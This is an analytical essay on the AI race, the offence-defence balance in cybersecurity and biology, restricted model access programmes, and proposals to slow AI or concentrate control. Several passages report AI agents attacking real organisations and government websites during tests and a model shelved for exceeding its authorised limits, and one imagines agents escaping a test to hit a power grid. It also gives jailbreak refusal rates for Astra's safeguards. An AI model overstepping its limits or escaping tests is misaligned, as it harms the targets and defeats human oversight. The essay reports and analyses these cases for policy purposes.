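Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed of the race is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety. In 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

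Brundage fears that competition will push armed forces to automate as well. This could lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before humans can intervene, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". He also thinks the balance of power could change within weeks or months. By contrast, the Cold War rivals took many years to develop the ideas and contacts that steadied their relationship.

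Some of his forecasts were too bold. He expected AI to make biological attacks far easier by the end of 2025, but the laboratory trial with that year's models found no clear benefit to novices. However, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in the summer of 2026. This supports his view that developers can't reliably control their systems, though it doesn't show that competition was the cause.

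The disagreement depends largely on whether a race can be both fast and open. Kreps's argument requires both, and she accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Companies have stayed somewhat open under pressure. OpenAI, for example, warned about Astra's cyber capabilities before releasing it. But governments would have more reason for secrecy if they thought a decisive system was close. Brundage's argument therefore seems stronger for the last part of the race, when speed and secrecy are likely to increase together.

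### What governments did in 2026

The cyberattacks that Britain, Canada and the European Commission described in the autumn hit government systems, not AI companies, so they don't look like attempts to hold back a rival's AI. But they illustrate the ambiguity that worries Kreps, because AI's role in them is still uncertain. A government that can't establish what AI did in an attack on its own computers will find it even harder to judge a rival's secret research.

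The United States and China have also begun to talk about these risks. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

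Such talks can reduce the danger that Jervis described. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. Talks are less likely to avert a preventive war, because China would still have to trust the United States not to exploit a decisive system once it had one. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a new AI without this restriction. But he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit.

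## Proposals for getting through the period safely

Talks between governments may prevent some wars, but they don't protect anyone from a new pathogen or a flaw in a power station's software. Other proposals are meant to shorten the defence lag, limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, or slow their arrival.

### Developing defences first

In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development for a policy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He cared most about the order in which technologies arrived. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers had those weapons.

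Holding back dangerous technologies would make them arrive less often, and speeding up protective ones would shorten the wait for defences against them. Bostrom thought the second approach was more practical because he doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential.

Protective technologies are often hard to identify. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that a missile shield can make a first strike more attractive, and that an army could vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing a disease. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate, while others hope geoengineering will limit global warming. Bostrom's 2002 list may be the best evidence of this difficulty, because it recommended superintelligence and surveillance as ways to reduce other risks. Nielsen suspects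 that few people would now include superintelligence, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

He accepts that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. But the long-run effects of new technologies are hard to predict, so he wants independent people to keep re-evaluating them. His criticism therefore seems less damaging for the years before AGI than for the distant future. Air filters and replacements for old industrial control systems already exist, and neither has an obvious use in an attack.

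In 2023 Buterin proposed his own version, called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He favours defences that people can use without relying on a central authority. An air filter, for instance, works no matter who runs the building. This partly answers Nielsen's worry about vaccines, since a defence is harder to turn into a weapon if everyone has it. But d/acc isn't enough on its own if even one cheap and catastrophic weapon has no adequate defence. Mirror bacteria could be such a weapon if they ever became easy to make.

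Research on defence can also help attackers directly. Researchers often build a working attack to show that a software flaw is serious. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, built attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). These attacks help Linux maintainers decide what to fix first, but they would be just as useful to a criminal who obtained them before users installed the fixes. Biologists have a similar problem when they study how a virus might escape a vaccine.

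If a research programme shortens the defence lag by a third but raises the arrival rate by half, the average number of undefended capabilities stays the same. Developers can do better by sharing only the protective results. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 through a restricted tool. The tool returns flaws and suggested fixes, but customers can't give the model other instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That seems right, though a list of flaws is still sensitive.

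### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI somewhat like nuclear material. The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to limit spread, mainly to terrorists and rogue states, and has three elements:

- **Chips.** Sellers would need a licence for each transfer of advanced AI chips, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said. The chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and stop working if someone moved them to another country.
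- **Model weights.** Companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. States would agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.
- **Access.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter what goes in and out. They would verify the identity of scientists who need fewer restrictions.

They don't propose making AI companies secure against a superpower's spies. They think this could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, and that isolating the remaining researchers at a remote site would make sabotage by rivals more likely. They consider publishing a model more dangerous than having a rival state steal it, because that state has reasons to keep it from terrorists.

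Chip controls are better at slowing the training of new models than at stopping someone from running an existing one. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model needs far fewer chips, and might rent them. Toner's comparison with uranium suggests that even controls on training would have to cover ever smaller groups of chips. The agreement on virology models seems more promising because it covers a narrow danger that no government wants, and would apply before publication, when access can still be restricted. But it would have to include China, whose companies publish many of the best open models.

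### Who could use Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing was a more limited form of nonproliferation. From 7 April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not release it to the public.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, noted that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

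By August the public had Claude Fable 5, a version of the successor model that blocks cyber work useful for both attack and defence. In October Anthropic opened applications to many more security teams, at three levels of access. The least restricted level is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, which the US government helps to vet, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. About six months passed before ordinary security teams could apply for the strongest cyber functions.

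### What the defenders achieved

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners to use Mythos Preview for defence found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about a month, and that several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and fixed them.

By July the partners had found at least 129,000 flaws of all severities. This figure comes from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, so the true total is probably much higher. Anthropic had found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. Developers had released only about 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, developers had fixed about 7 per cent of the flaws found.

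Fixing was slowest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Finders usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, and it was still early in that period, so more patches were likely to follow. But some maintainers could not keep up and asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies using a weaker public model to check their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to companies being able to fix their own code rather than wait for volunteers.

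In November, the security company VulnCheck published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe real vulnerabilities.

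These figures appear to cover Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, so they leave out most of what the partners found in their own products. The number of fixes is probably too low, because some developers patch flaws without announcing it. Still, these omissions are unlikely to explain such a large gap. More than 30,000 findings were not yet public. Many may be duplicates or mistakes, but anyone who stole the list would have a useful guide to unfixed software.

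VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws in time. To tell which is right, we would need to know what attackers would have found without the programme.

Glasswing seems to have given an advantage to organisations that own their software and employ enough engineers to fix it. For volunteer projects, it mostly moved the delay from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for using its models to help secure open-source software. The credits may help with writing patches, but maintainers still have to review them.

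### How soon others caught up

In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. OpenAI was already close, since its GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated corporate attack. If open-weight models lagged by about six months, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level around October.

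The defenders' head start was therefore between a few weeks and about half a year, depending on whether the attacker could misuse a rival company's model or had to wait for an open one.

### The restrictions on Astra

OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra. The public version, which became available in September, refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Fortune (2026), only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, could initially use the model's full functions. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

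The public can use a restricted version of Astra, so its safeguards have to stop people from getting round the restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into disallowed cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The true chance should be lower because OpenAI also filters requests and monitors accounts. One answer is also far from a complete attack.

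Stricter safeguards also hinder defenders. In one test of attacks over a network, Astra refused every task even with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

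OpenAI partly addressed this on 5 November by giving selected customers GPT-6 Cyber through a less restricted programme, Daybreak Red. OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla soon began adding fixes. OpenAI had also sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The work on Linux cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws that the model could exploit. A large company can easily afford this, and so can a well-funded criminal group once it has a comparable model.

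The results for Astra itself are harder to judge, because OpenAI has not named most of the early users and because GPT-6 Cyber is a different model. The head start over open-weight models had lasted about three months by December, and the NCSC expects it to end in 2027.

### Calls to slow the frontier

Restricting who can use a model does not slow the development of the next one. Two prominent appeals in 2026 addressed the pace of AI development: the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September. If better AI makes other dangerous inventions arrive faster, slowing AI development would slow their arrival and give defenders more time.

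Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies should control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Evaluators could help companies notice danger and help outsiders check the companies' claims, but they would not slow AI progress by themselves. Coordinating the pace across the industry would slow it, but this requires rival companies to agree.

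OpenAI had already paused some of its work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported a further pause in September, after agents probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters.

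These pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay, but OpenAI paused to secure its own systems, not to give hospitals or water companies time to prepare. The pauses were also short. If the length of cyber task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a complete two-week halt makes the tasks the next model can complete only about 7 per cent shorter than they would have been. By December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

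Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that companies can act separately when they see a problem. But each company decides by its own standards, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the danger comes from the whole industry's pace, one company's delay would also do little to reduce it.

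Donald Trump's opposition went further. In September he rejected guardrails on AI and, according to Axios, thought the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Yet the Trump administration has been willing to control who can use AI. In June it signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop describes as scaled back, and it helps Anthropic choose who can use its least restricted models. According to Anthropic, the administration also issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newer versions of both were in use by October. So its actions have been much closer to limiting spread than to lowering the arrival rate.

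An international slowdown would be harder still. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call a voluntary halt implausible because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and no one could verify that a rival had stopped. Nielsen sees more value in imperfect restrictions, comparing bans to the locks on his house, which are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also thinks public opposition may have delayed or stopped some kinds of nuclear technology by making them more expensive.

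Who is right depends on the danger. A slowdown that some developers evade can still give many defenders a few more months to install patches. But it may help little, or even do harm, if the danger is that a secret project builds a decisive system first. The effect on total risk also depends on whether the slowdown covers all AI progress or only the last step to AGI.

### Policing and global governance

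Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers much stronger measures. It discusses preventive policing for a world where destruction has become too easy, with the state watching people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing a catastrophic attack. In its most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI passes suspicious activity to human officers. This would limit how many people could use a capability even after the instructions were public.

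Policing within states would not stop governments from attacking each other or refusing to police their own people. To address these problems, Bostrom discussed effective global governance, meaning an authority or set of institutions that could reliably settle such conflicts and enforce agreements. If one pathogen could kill people everywhere, policing in 190 countries might help little if another country let anyone make it.

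Bostrom acknowledged that these remedies are dangerous, warning that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He argued that such measures might be necessary in some possible worlds, not that governments should adopt them now.

### Whether concentrated control is unavoidable

A more ambitious argument is that offence-favouring technology leaves no alternative to concentrated power. Suppose AI eventually lets people build a cheap weapon that can destroy civilisation and that no defence can stop. Deterrence would fail once thousands of groups had the weapon, because some would not care about retaliation. Safety would require keeping the weapon, and any AI that could design it, away from nearly everyone. The enforcer, perhaps the United States and China acting together, would need overwhelming power.

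The conclusion is hard to avoid if every premise is true, but the cases so far only partly support the first premise. AI-driven cyberattacks have done far less damage than that premise describes, and making a pathogen still requires DNA, equipment and practical skill.

Governments can often control such physical requirements without watching everyone, for example by guarding fissile material or making companies screen DNA orders. Only a weapon that is catastrophic, practically impossible to defend against and free of such requirements would make the kind of surveillance in Bostrom's illustration necessary. No known weapon clearly meets all three conditions, though AI might find one or remove the physical requirements for existing weapons.

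Some people who accept the argument also think most people could still live well under concentrated control. If AI made goods extremely cheap, even a few generous members of the ruling group could support everyone else at little cost to themselves. This may be true, but everyone's welfare would then depend on the rulers' goodwill. Past rulers needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, who could sometimes force concessions by refusing to cooperate. A government whose AI did most of the work and fighting would need them much less.

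The risk that concentrated control will be abused has to be weighed against the risk it is meant to prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that without special controls the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year during a dangerous decade and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. Suppose also that concentrated control keeps this risk at 0.1 per cent throughout, but adds a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the controllers establish a permanent tyranny.

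| Policy | Chance of catastrophe or permanent tyranny over 30 years |
|---|---|
| No concentrated control | 11% |
| Control for the dangerous decade only | 8% |
| Control for all 30 years | 17% |

With these numbers, control is worthwhile if it ends on time and harmful if it doesn't. A higher risk of catastrophe would strengthen the case for control, and a higher risk of abuse would weaken it. Tyranny and catastrophe count as equally bad in the table, which many people would dispute.

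The case for temporary control therefore depends on someone being able to end it. Courts, elections and rival states have sometimes forced governments to give up emergency powers, but they would be much less likely to succeed against a government that alone controlled a decisive system. An arrangement between several states would preserve some outside pressure, but each would have to trust the others not to leave and use the same technology on their own.
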